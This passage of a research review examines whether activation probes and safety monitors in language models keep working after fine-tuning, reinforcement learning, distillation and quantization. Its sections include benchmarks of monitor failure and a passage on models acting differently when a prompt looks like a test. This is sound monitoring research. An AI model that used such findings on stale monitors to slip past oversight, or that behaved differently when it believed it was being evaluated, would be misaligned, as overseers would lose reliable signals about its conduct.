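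The comparison of methods is better, because SFT and RLVR worked on the same problems with the same starting models. But RLVR used a lower learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁶) and fewer than half as many steps as SFT on MATH, so it may have changed the models less partly because it trained them less. The sweep over β is the cleanest manipulation, since it changes almost nothing except how far the model may stray from the original. In the two models that Elcock and colleagues used for it, the mean behavioural drift fell from 4.68 points without a penalty to 2.29 at β = 0.5, so distance from the starting model evidently matters. The penalty is unlikely to explain RLVR's advantage, though. GRPO also included one, but its coefficient was only 0.005, a tenth of the weakest in the sweep, and SFT still drifted by 4.26 points at that weakest setting.

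### Does internal change track behaviour?

Across models and checkpoints, Elcock and colleagues correlated the change in each concept's distance ratio with the change in the matching behaviour. All seven correlations were significant, with |r| ranging from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking; the value for refusal was 0.81. The confidence intervals treat the points as independent, although they come from closely related training runs.

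The correlation is negative for power-seeking and sycophancy. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent the absence of the behaviour, or that the benchmark may be scored in reverse. The first explanation can't apply to this measure, because the distance between two means doesn't depend on which is subtracted from the other. If the benchmark's scoring doesn't explain the negative sign either, compression was associated with better behaviour for some concepts and worse behaviour for others, and a monitor based on these distances would need a separate calibration for each concept.

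Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the strength of the link depends on which token is read. Across their 138 models, the rise in harmful compliance had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the separation the frozen probe kept at the last template token, but only 0.16 with the separation at the request. Elcock and colleagues read the last input token, where a strong link is expected because the model is about to act. Neither result shows that the internal change causes the behaviour.

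Blackwell's *The Internal–Output Decorrelation* reports the opposite pattern from 12 LoRA runs on four text datasets, using models of three sizes from 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the 70-billion-parameter model, more internal change went with less change in the output, at a rank correlation of −0.80. That correlation rests on only about four points, and a third of all possible orderings of four points give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative. The sample is too small to overturn the larger studies, but the result is a reasonable warning against using the total amount of internal change as a proxy for behaviour.

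### A direction that turned under reinforcement learning

A concept direction can rotate without changing length, so a probe trained before fine-tuning may fail afterward even if the distance ratio is 1. Elcock and colleagues found that RLVR preserves these distances, but that doesn't establish whether old probes still work.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) measured the angle between a concept's directions before and after GRPO, comparing Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers, with a public checkpoint that someone else had trained from it on GSM8K. The concept was the difference between reasoning problems and factual recall questions, with 200 examples of each, roughly matched for length. The cosine between the two directions, averaged over the layers, was 0.453, an angle of about 63°. The directions agreed closely in the earliest layers, diverged most around layer 15, where the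 cosine fell to about 0.17, and partly realigned after that. The directions of fitted probes rotated by a similar amount, but a probe refitted to the new checkpoint had an AUC of 1.00 at its best layer, the same as before.

Nabi did not test a frozen probe, but the formulas from the previous section give a rough estimate of how one would have performed. The best probe reached 99.75% accuracy on the original model, which corresponds to a separation d′ of about 5.6. If the classes were round clouds and training only rotated the line between their means, a frozen probe would have an AUC of about 0.96 at the average cosine and 0.75 at the lowest. So a frozen probe might have kept working in many layers but done badly in the middle ones.

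An angle of 63° is surprisingly large compared with the 17° to 35° that Tsatsos found between base models and their distilled successors. The difference may partly come from the measurement, because Tsatsos rescaled each coordinate first, while Nabi compared raw directions, which a few very large coordinates can dominate. The activations as a whole also changed. The average cosine between the two models' activations for the same prompt fell from 0.99 at the first layer to 0.49 at the last. Without the direction of an unrelated concept as a control, it is unclear whether mathematics training rotated this concept's direction in particular.

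Mathematics problems and trivia questions use such different words that a classifier using only word frequencies had an AUC of 0.99 on the same examples. Almost any working language model would separate them, so the concept's survival with an AUC of 1.00 is less impressive than it sounds. Nabi compared only one trained checkpoint with its base, so the rotation can't be attributed to the mathematics data rather than to GRPO or the unknown amount of training.

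Decodability results were similar for a harder concept, a single arithmetic error planted in a chain of reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how activations encoded this error across 13 checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by 3.3 points, but the encoding of errors did not change. The same method detected an effect of RLVR at the output token (AUC 0.93), and the effect was concentrated where the model produces its answer, as in Cao and colleagues' supervised runs. The study covers only arithmetic in one small model, so it can't show whether training on code would have a different effect.

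### Does training on a topic spoil the monitor for that topic?

A company that trains its model to handle personal data more carefully would want to know whether its privacy monitor is now the one most likely to fail. Duan's benchmark, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, is the largest experiment that bears on this. It uses two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four frozen probes. The probes detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that look unsafe. Duan calls the last probe a refusal monitor.

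Duan tested three LoRA adapters (small matrices that LoRA adds to a model and trains), each trained on different data: general instructions, safety and refusal, and rewriting text to remove personal information. Duan also tested copies of these adapters merged into the model's main weights, and a safety adapter trained with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model, meaning one stored at reduced precision. For comparison, other versions of the models were quantized but not trained on new data.

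The experiment covered 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe sample. The frozen probe's AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of the LoRA cells, 43% of the merged cells and 54% of the QLoRA cells, against 1.9% of the quantized ones. The merged copies failed in almost exactly the same cells as the originals, so the cause is the change in the model and not the way it runs. The gap between fine-tuning and quantization is too wide to dismiss, but the 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from only eight separately trained adapters, four for each model, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. The QLoRA figure comes from safety data alone, while the LoRA figure averages three kinds of data, so QLoRA's higher rate may reflect the data as well as the reduced precision.

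The monitors differed more than the methods of fine-tuning did:

| Monitor | Median AUC before the update | Cells with a drop of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.993 | 8% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 36% |
| Privacy | 0.848 | 57% |

These rates include the quantized cells, which hardly ever failed. Among fine-tuned cells alone, the privacy monitor's rate must be above 80%.

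Across all four monitors, the better a monitor was at the start, the less often it failed. A similar pattern should appear even if every concept direction moves equally, because rotation lowers a probe's AUC less when the classes are well separated. If each class's activations form a round cloud, a 40° rotation would lower the AUC by 0.064 for a probe that started at the privacy monitor's level, 0.055 for harmfulness, 0.036 for high stakes and 0.023 for refusal. Only the first two drops would exceed the 0.05 threshold.

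The starting point doesn't account for everything, because the privacy direction also seems to have moved more than the refusal direction. In a smaller set of tests, the privacy monitor lost 0.13 to 0.15, which corresponds to a rotation of 56° to 59° in the same simple picture. The refusal monitor's median loss in those tests was at most 0.01, equivalent to about 30°. Duan suggests that the presence of a phone number or an address is a fine detail that occupies directions of low variance, where training can easily displace it, but did not test this.

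The privacy monitor seems to be fragile under fine-tuning in general, with at most a small extra loss from training on privacy. Its AUC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 across all three updates in the smaller set, which included safety-style training as well as the privacy adapter. Duan writes that privacy-targeted training degraded the monitor most, but a difference of 0.02 between updates is no larger than chance variation in training. When Duan trained the safety adapter three times with different seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024.

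The harmfulness monitor, by contrast, degraded mainly under safety-style updates and lost only 0.017 under the privacy adapter. This is the benchmark's clearest sign of an effect tied to the topic of the data.

The refusal monitor's labels come from XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them, so it learns to recognise unsafe prompts rather than to predict whether the model will refuse. Its stability under safety training, which changes how a model refuses, therefore can't show that such training leaves the representation of refusal unchanged. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the probe at the last template token came closer to measuring an inclination to refuse, since before any further training it also flagged many harmless prompts that chat models tend to reject. Wherever refusal weakened, the probe lost between about a quarter and four-fifths of its separation, even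 though the training included no safety data.

In Duan's tests, retraining the probes recovered nearly all of the losses. The size of the losses again depended on which token position the probes read. The main probes read the last token of the prompt. In 12 additional tests, probes that read the response lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) used linear probes to predict the difficulty of mathematics and programming problems. Task-specific fine-tuning modestly improved the probes in 7-billion-parameter models and made them slightly worse in most 32-billion-parameter ones. Specialised training therefore did not reliably make difficulty easier to read from the models' representations, but it did little harm.

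Harmful training data had a much larger effect. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned five models on harmful code and found that their harmfulness direction rotated by an average of 54.4°. Their probability of beginning an answer with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. A training method designed to protect refusal reduced the average rotation to 20.4°. In the round-cloud picture, a frozen probe would keep about 58% of its separation after the larger rotation and 94% after the smaller one. In Cao and colleagues' Code-Alpaca runs, by contrast, harmless code left the harmfulness probe intact at the request. This suggests that the harm mattered more than the code, but the two studies used different models, training recipes and measures. Settling the question would require a matched pair of harmful and harmless code datasets.

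### Narrow data and mixed data

Datasets on a single subject are also more uniform than the mixtures used to train real chat models, and this uniformity has its own effect on a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. It ran each trained model and its original on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions. These averages revealed the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it. For example, a model trained on baking facts produced words about cooking.

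An average change that persists across unrelated text is a constant shift, which can make fixed thresholds inaccurate without changing a linear probe's AUC. The evidence suggests overfitting, since removing the shift made the fine-tuned model worse on its training data and better on unrelated data. Mixing general pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, though in some cases the model then learned less of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Varying the examples so that they no longer shared one concept also helped.

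This is one of the few experiments that change only the data mix, and it suggests a problem with every comparison between subjects. A set of 1,600 arithmetic problems is less varied than a set of general instructions, as well as being on a different topic. If a frozen threshold fails after training on the arithmetic but still works after training on the instructions, the arithmetic set's uniformity could be the reason. The result also limits what narrow experiments can predict about commercial models, which developers usually train on a mix of mathematics, code and conversation.

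### Equal training is not equal change

Cao and colleagues used the same number of examples and training steps for every dataset, but the activations moved further in some models than in others. At the last template token, the median movement in the models that kept refusing was 0.84 times the original distance between the harmful and harmless means. In the models that refused less, the movement ranged from 0.97 to 1.91 times that distance. Nearly all the models that refused less had trained on instruction-style data. Such data may therefore harm the probe because of their content, or because 200 steps on them change the model more at this position.

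Even in these experiments, the distance activations move only partly explains whether a probe keeps working. At the request's last token, activations in some fully fine-tuned Llama models moved by up to 1.5 times the distance between the classes, and the frozen probe still worked, so the movement must have been mostly in directions the probe does not use. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) also found that the size of the new directions fine-tuning adds to a model varies by domain.

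Researchers have already done suitable training runs, but they were mainly interested in test scores. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) applied reinforcement learning separately to mathematics and code. Mathematics training improved performance on puzzles and often reduced performance on code. *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) trained six models on a balanced mixture of ten kinds of code and found that the effect depended on the starting model. Qwen3 gained 1.4 points in mathematics and lost 6.5 in code, while Gemma-2 gained 0.5 in code and lost 3.0 in mathematics. Because the same subject can change two models' scores in opposite directions, an effect on legibility in one model family may not carry over to another either. Applying frozen and refitted probes to checkpoints like these, matched for distance from the starting model, would test the effect of subject far more directly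 than any experiment so far.

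## Probes compared across the published stages of post-training

A few developers publish the base model and a checkpoint after each stage of post-training (SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning). Researchers can run the same probe test on all of them to find the stage at which a concept becomes easier or harder to read. These checkpoints come from the pipelines used to train real chat and reasoning models. Small LoRA experiments only approximate those pipelines.

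Each published stage changes the data, the method and the amount of training together, and SFT almost always comes first. For Olmo 3 Think, Karouzos and colleagues count about 200,000 pairs of answers at the DPO stage, less than a tenth of the number of examples at SFT. So if a probe's accuracy changes at SFT and then stays flat, the cause could be imitation training, or just that SFT was the first and largest round of further training.

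### Gains at supervised fine-tuning

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested the four public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on what they call binding. Each prompt lists several entities with a one-word task for each, followed by a block of distracting tokens and a question about one entity's task. The pairs are new in every trial, so the model has to find the answer in the prompt. A linear probe predicts the task from the activation at the last token of the question.

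The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 on the base model to 0.953 on the SFT checkpoint, and the model's failures fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials. Later stages made little further difference, with 49 failures after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning.

Binding therefore became more legible at SFT, but perhaps only because the model became better at the task. It answered 206 trials correctly before SFT and 342 after, and the probe reads the token where the model must have the answer ready. Almost any training that improved the model's answers would also help a probe at that position. The comparison covers only one model.

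The last stage of OLMo 2's post-training is reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to mathematics problems and compliance with formatting and similar instructions. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran this stage with the developer's original commands and found that it neither helped nor harmed how well the probe could read bindings. However, the probe had little room left to improve, and the training penalized the model for moving away from its state at the start of the stage.

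The truth of a statement is a useful second test, because the model can represent it without having to state it. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built pairs of short factual statements that differ only in the answer, such as whether a named man served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. They refitted a linear probe on each checkpoint of Olmo 3 and gave every checkpoint its prompts in the same format, so formatting can't explain the differences in AUC:

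| Model | Labelled examples | Base model | Post-trained checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1,000,000 | 0.889 | about 0.904 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.89–0.90 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1,000,000 | 0.928 | about 0.938 |

With a million labels, the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints were within 0.002 of each other, so the whole gain had appeared by the end of SFT. The gain was three to five times larger with a thousand labels than with a million. Post-training mostly made truth easier to find from few examples and only slightly raised the best accuracy a linear probe could reach.

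The chat versions of Qwen2.5 show the same pattern at all seven sizes. According to Wu and Wei's fitted curves, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter base model needs about 100 labels to get halfway from chance to its best AUC, while a probe on the chat version needs fewer than 32, the smallest number they tested. The newer Qwen3.5 family doesn't fit the pattern. The post-trained 27-billion-parameter model had a probe error (one minus AUC) of 0.036, slightly worse than the 0.032 that the trend among Qwen3.5 base models predicts.

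Much of the drop in Olmo 3's probe error came before post-training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the error fell from 0.151 to 0.105 during the second stage of pretraining, when the developers added selected mathematics, code and instruction data. Post-training as a whole then lowered it from 0.111 in the released base model to 0.096. A base model trained on plainer text might have improved more during SFT.

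### Reinforcement learning on code alone

The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models avoid some of these problems because they skip SFT and have a separate branch for each subject. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran the binding test on published checkpoints from the code branch. Across 2,400 training steps, the model's recall with ten pairs in the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the accuracy of a refitted probe showed no trend. Training on code seems to have made the model worse at reporting the pairs without making them harder for a probe to read.

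The evidence for that is thin. Recall fell by 24 answers in 300, or about two standard errors if the trials were independent. The trend analysis used only five checkpoints. With so few, even a nearly perfect decline (a rank correlation of −0.9) has a p-value of 0.083, so the analysis would have missed a moderate loss of legibility.

A separate analysis in the same paper, the comparison of frozen and refitted probes described earlier, did detect one. The refitted probe lost about half as much as the frozen one. The reported p-values imply seven checkpoints, and the frozen probe got worse at every one. The two analyses agree on the model's subject of training but not on whether a new probe can recover everything, so the frozen probe's decline is the firmer result.

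Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for the mathematics and instruction-following branches. Without it, the frozen probe's decline can't be attributed to training on code, because any reinforcement learning that starts from the base model might have the same effect.

### A direction that settles after supervised fine-tuning

Language models sometimes behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for an internal representation of the difference between tests and real use. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua et al. (2025). The prompts in each pair differ only in whether the model is talking to a real user or an evaluator. They computed a direction by taking the difference between the mean last-token activations for the two kinds of prompts, and tested it on real user conversations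 and questions from an honesty benchmark.

In both sizes of Olmo 3, the base model already separated the two kinds of prompt to some extent. The AUC rose at SFT and stayed about the same afterwards, as it did for truth. The directions show a sharper break:

| Checkpoints compared | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO and Think with one another | at least 0.998 | under 4° |
| Base with any later checkpoint, 7B | 0.72 | 44° |
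| Base with any later checkpoint, 32B | 0.83 | 34° |

Using the same 16 pairs on every checkpoint probably raises all these cosines, because each direction contains the same accidental features of the prompts. That can't explain why the base model differs from the rest, but prompt format might explain part of that difference. Heidari and colleagues used each model's official chat template. A base model has not learned to treat the template as a conversation, so the last token may play a different role in that model.

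Assuming activations form round clouds, a probe fitted on the 7B base model would capture 72% of the separation available after SFT, and a probe fitted on the SFT checkpoint would lose almost no separation through DPO and reinforcement learning. Anyone who plans to reuse a probe should therefore fit it after SFT, but still check the alarm threshold at each update, since Shire and Kim's frozen threshold failed even between two chat versions.

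The direction's effect on behaviour changed between stages even though the direction itself was stable. When Heidari and colleagues added it to the 7B model's activations during generation, the model became more likely to remark that it was being tested, and this effect grew from stage to stage. In the 32B model, the effect was strongest in the base model, weakened after SFT and recovered somewhat in the Think version. Without the intervention, the probe's score hardly predicted which prompts would lead to such a remark, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every checkpoint.

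### The text and the place where the answer forms

All the probes in this section so far read the last token of a prompt. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared that position with the text itself. He gave German texts, each written by either a person or an AI, to six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and to their post-trained versions. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, and the prompt then asked who had written each one.

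Laubrock fitted a linear probe for authorship on the base model and tested it on the final model, and vice versa. He standardised each checkpoint's activations with its own means and spreads, so only each probe's direction stayed fixed. He measured the transfer deficit, which is how much lower the separation d′ is for a transferred probe than for one fitted on the test checkpoint.

Probes that read the average activation over the text transferred well, with a mean loss of separation of at most 0.15 at any depth. Probes that read the last token of the prompt lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers. For scale, a loss of 1.0 from a starting separation of 2.66, the median for the newspaper segments, lowers the AUC from 0.97 to 0.88.

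The good result for the text is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. On most of the newspaper and textbook measurements, the probes reached the highest d′ that the number of texts allows, so a small deterioration would not show. The short chat messages were harder, but the largest deficit there in any model was still only 0.16. A classifier that counted words also identified authorship at least as well as the probes, so post-training would have had to damage quite basic information about the text before the probes failed.

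At the last token, some of the information also became harder to read with a refitted probe. These probes did worse after post-training in four of the six model families on at least one kind of text. The largest loss was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries. OLMo 2 showed no decline. These losses contrast with the gain for bindings, likely because post-training teaches a model to answer questions about its prompt but rarely to detect AI writing. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text.

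SFT greatly improved the answers of two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Even before SFT, a probe fitted on negated statements separated true from false ones perfectly in both models. But a probe fitted on plain statements had an AUC on the negated ones of about 0.18 in the OLMo 2 base model and 0.16 in Apertus, so it usually scored false statements above true ones. It apparently detected whether the city and country matched, regardless of the word "not". After SFT, a probe fitted in the same way reached 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 0.98 in Apertus.

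A probe labelled "truth" can measure something different before and after post-training, even when the researcher refits it on each checkpoint. A researcher who tests the probe only on the kind of statement used to fit it would not see the change.

Laubrock also swapped activations between base and SFT checkpoints to locate the source of the difference in their answers. He ran one checkpoint on the prompt, replaced its activations at one layer and chosen tokens with the other checkpoint's, and let it finish. For authorship, swapping the tokens of the text had no effect from about the middle of the network onward, but swapping the tokens after the text transferred most or all of the difference. In Apertus, swapping the text tokens in lower layers transferred part of it. For negated statements in OLMo 2, swapping only the statement's tokens at layer 12 transferred up to 82% of the improvement.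 SFT thus changed the representation of the text itself in some cases, so a probe on the text tokens is safer than one on later tokens, but SFT can still affect it.

### Adding a judgment to the training data

Laubrock then ran an experiment that comes much closer to isolating the effect of the training data's content. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in other runs added 1,994 judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a news text. The labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that AI text is formal. The table shows the transfer deficit between the base model and the fine-tuned one, at the last token in the upper third of the layers.

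| Judgments added to the conversations | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Correct labels | 2.09 | 1.19 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Random labels | 0.86 | 0.97 |

At the text tokens, the deficit was at most 0.02 in all but one condition, where it was 0.15. Probes refitted at the last token worked about as well as probes did before training. Almost all the damage therefore came from the old probes being out of date, and it was confined to the last token, where the model forms its answer.

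A little training on the question that a probe was built to answer can thus make the old probe much worse, even when the training labels are random. It is unclear how much of this effect is specific to authorship, because any training to give one-word verdicts might reorganise the representation at the last token. Laubrock also trained models on an unrelated yes-or-no judgment of the same texts. Probing these models could have settled the question, but Laubrock did not include them in the probe analysis.

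Fine-tuning on correct labels also changed what information the model's answers reflected. The answers became almost perfectly accurate on held-out news but fell below chance on chat messages, because the features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats. Across 300 chat messages, the answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a probe for AI-written news fitted on the base model. The information the fine-tuned model used was already legible in the base model.

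### Effective rank and decodability

Post-training also changes how evenly activations spread across directions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured this on the published stages of Tülu 3.1, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B. They used the effective rank

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th principal direction. Two directions with equal shares have an effective rank of 2. If one of them holds 90% of the variance, the figure is 1.38. In Tülu the effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR.

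Effective rank doesn't measure whether two classes are separable, so it can't show that SFT makes concepts easier to separate or that RLVR makes them harder to separate. The tenfold stretch in the earlier example would change the effective rank a great deal, but not the accuracy of the best refitted probe. The variance might also come from differences between texts that are unrelated to the concept.

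A lower rank could still hurt a probe, because fitting procedures tend to neglect directions with little variance. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy on a science quiz fell from 0.970 to 0.155, while removing those ten left it at 0.966. Much of the information the model uses evidently lies in directions with little variance, which a probe could miss. Li and colleagues did not fit probes to the Tülu stages, so it is still a conjecture that the fall in rank under RLVR reduces legibility.

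### Why studies of reinforcement learning disagree

Published estimates of how far reinforcement learning moves representations vary widely. Nabi found a cosine of about 0.45 between a concept's directions before and after GRPO. The evaluation direction in Olmo 3 kept a cosine of at least 0.998 through DPO and reinforcement learning, and a comparison in the next section gives 0.9998 for reinforcement-learning checkpoints. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports a similarity to the base model of 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, for models with about the same accuracy on the new task.

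Some of the disagreement comes from the measures. *RL's Razor* used a variant of centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of texts. *PRISM* (2026) gives the linear version as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where each row of X and Y holds one text's activations in the two models, after subtracting the mean, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating every activation in one model leaves CKA unchanged, because the texts keep their distances from one another. The same rotation can reduce a frozen probe to chance. High similarity after reinforcement learning is therefore compatible with Nabi's large angle, and it doesn't show that old probes still work.

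An estimate can also depend on the text the researcher feeds the model. *RL's Razor* used Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training, whereas Nabi compared mathematics problems with factual questions after training on mathematics. In *PRISM*, after additional pretraining rather than reinforcement learning, one model's final layer had a CKA of about 0.89 on Wikipedia and web text but 0.63 on mathematics problems.

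The measured change also depends on the token position. *PRISM* averages activations over all tokens of a text, so a change confined to the last of 100 tokens shifts the average by only a hundredth of that change. In Laubrock's data, CKA between base and post-trained checkpoints of OLMo 2, Apertus and OLMo 3 was at least 0.97 for the text but had medians of 0.65 to 0.85 at the last token. The effect of layer depth is less consistent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied one fixed SAE to 13 GRPO checkpoints, and the largest change in any feature's average strength was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. Nabi's directions, by contrast, diverged most in the middle layers.

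The starting point probably matters as well. The Olmo 3 code branch began from the base model, so reinforcement learning had to teach it both how to answer and how to write correct programs. The evaluation direction was measured in a pipeline where SFT had already taught the answer format. The results from the fixed SAE fit this explanation, since the features that grew stronger mostly represented formatting and the scaffolding of reasoning.

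Representations can change more during longer training, and the frozen binding probe did get steadily worse over the code run. But a model's outputs can change without a particular concept direction turning. The 7B Think model is one of the models whose evaluation direction hardly turned, even though Ettinger and colleagues report that its outputs moved further and further from its starting point during reinforcement learning.

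Model size is the hardest of these factors to judge. Nabi's model has 0.6 billion parameters, while the models with very stable evaluation directions have 7 and 32 billion. The evaluation direction also rotated less during SFT in the larger Olmo model than in the smaller one. This is consistent with bigger models changing less, but two sizes with different training runs can't establish it. None of these studies applied the same reinforcement learning to several sizes and compared concept directions.

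Nabi's checkpoint was trained on mathematics, Ravulapalli and Chadha's on code, and the Olmo 3 Think models on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and general questions. The studies also differed in other ways, including the concept each one probed, so the gap between 0.45 and 0.998 is very weak evidence of which subject changes representations most.

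## Probes moved unchanged from a base model to its chat and reasoning versions

Tsatsos trained a probe to detect harmful requests on a base model, then applied it unchanged to chat and reasoning models built on that base. It worked about as well on the later models, even though the concept direction had rotated by 17° to 35°. In Duan's benchmark, by contrast, frozen monitors often failed after much lighter fine-tuning. The two studies tested different concepts and read different tokens, and these differences seem to explain most of the conflict.

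### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and three general base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has a chat version from the base model's developer and a reasoning version from the company DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning versions by distillation, fine-tuning the four base models on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1, without reinforcement learning.

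Tsatsos trained the probe on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not, so a probe that detects only the word "kill" can't tell them apart. He gave every model the prompts as raw text, without a chat template, so that all three models in a family received identical tokens. He then averaged each prompt's activations over its last eight tokens at one layer, rescaled each coordinate, and fitted a logistic regression.

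He then divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping safe prompts together with the unsafe ones that share their vocabulary. He trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each group had been the test group once. He also used the seven training groups to choose the layer. When Tsatsos moved the probe to a successor, he kept the layer, the weights and the base model's rescaling. The table gives the average AUC over the eight test groups.

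| Base model | Successor | Base probe on the base | Base probe on the successor | New probe on the successor | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reasoning | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reasoning | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
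| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reasoning | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The frozen probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. The 95% intervals for the reasoning models all include zero, but the interval for the mathematics model extends to −0.045, so a moderate loss is still possible there. The intervals are also too narrow, because any two of the eight training sets share six groups.

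Tsatsos repeated the test on 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench, which the probe had not been trained on. The AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 across the eight successors, falling slightly in two.

The probes sometimes failed on particular kinds of prompt, which these averages don't show. When Tsatsos fixed one layer for each model family, the Llama probe lost 0.019 on average after distillation, but 0.125 on prompts about historical events.

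### A gain that hides staleness

The frozen probe's AUC held steady partly because harmful requests became easier to detect with a probe. A new probe trained on each of the eight successors had an AUC 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base probe's on the base model. Wu and Wei found a similar gain for truth probes in Olmo 3.

In the Llama reasoning model, lost legibility is 0.908 − 0.930 = −0.022, which is a gain in legibility, and staleness is 0.930 − 0.897 = 0.033. The gain offsets most of the staleness, so the frozen probe's AUC falls by only 0.011. Staleness was between 0.006 and 0.033 in every pair on XSTest. An auditor who only compared the frozen probe's scores before and after the update would miss the staleness.

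On unfamiliar prompts, the unchanged probe sometimes outperformed a refitted one. On OR-Bench, the unchanged probe scored 0.763 on the mathematics chat model, while the refitted probe scored 0.735. Both were trained on XSTest, and the weights that work best on those prompts may not work best on others.

In the table, the harmfulness direction rotates by 33.6° in the mathematics chat model and by 17° to 24° in the other chat models. The larger rotation could reflect mathematics training or model size, because the mathematics model is also the smallest of the four and the rotation under chat training shrinks steadily as the models get larger. Distillation rotated the direction by about as much in the mathematics family as in the Llama family. The reasoning models can't be used to compare post-training domains either, because they all learned from the same kind of R1 data.

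### Why the rotation did so little damage

To check whether training had specifically rotated the harmfulness direction, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. He made 35 of them by splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four in every possible way. For the other three, he labelled prompts by whether they begin with "How", contain a capitalised word after the first, or are longer than the median.

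After distillation, the harmfulness direction had rotated slightly more than all 35 split directions in three families and slightly less than all of them in the mathematics family. The margins were only about 0.01 in cosine, and the prompt-length direction rotated more than the harmfulness direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to rotate directions in these models by 30° to 35° generally.

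By the cosine rule for round clouds, the frozen probe should keep 82% to 86% of the separation that a new probe finds in the reasoning models. It actually kept more in every family:

| Reasoning model's family | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86% | 95% |

Part of the rotation may have been perpendicular to the probe's weights, in the directions Lee and Kondor call probe-invisible. The evidence for this is modest, because the p-value of 0.035 was calculated from only four numbers, and in the chat models the probe kept more than predicted in two families and less in the other two.

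An ordinary angle can also mislead because it treats all directions as equally important, including those along which the prompts hardly vary. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, instead compare two probes u and v by

similarity(u, v) = uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu · vᵀMv)

where M is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45° apart, with an ordinary cosine of 0.71. Their weighted similarity is 0.995, because they give nearly the same scores to real inputs.

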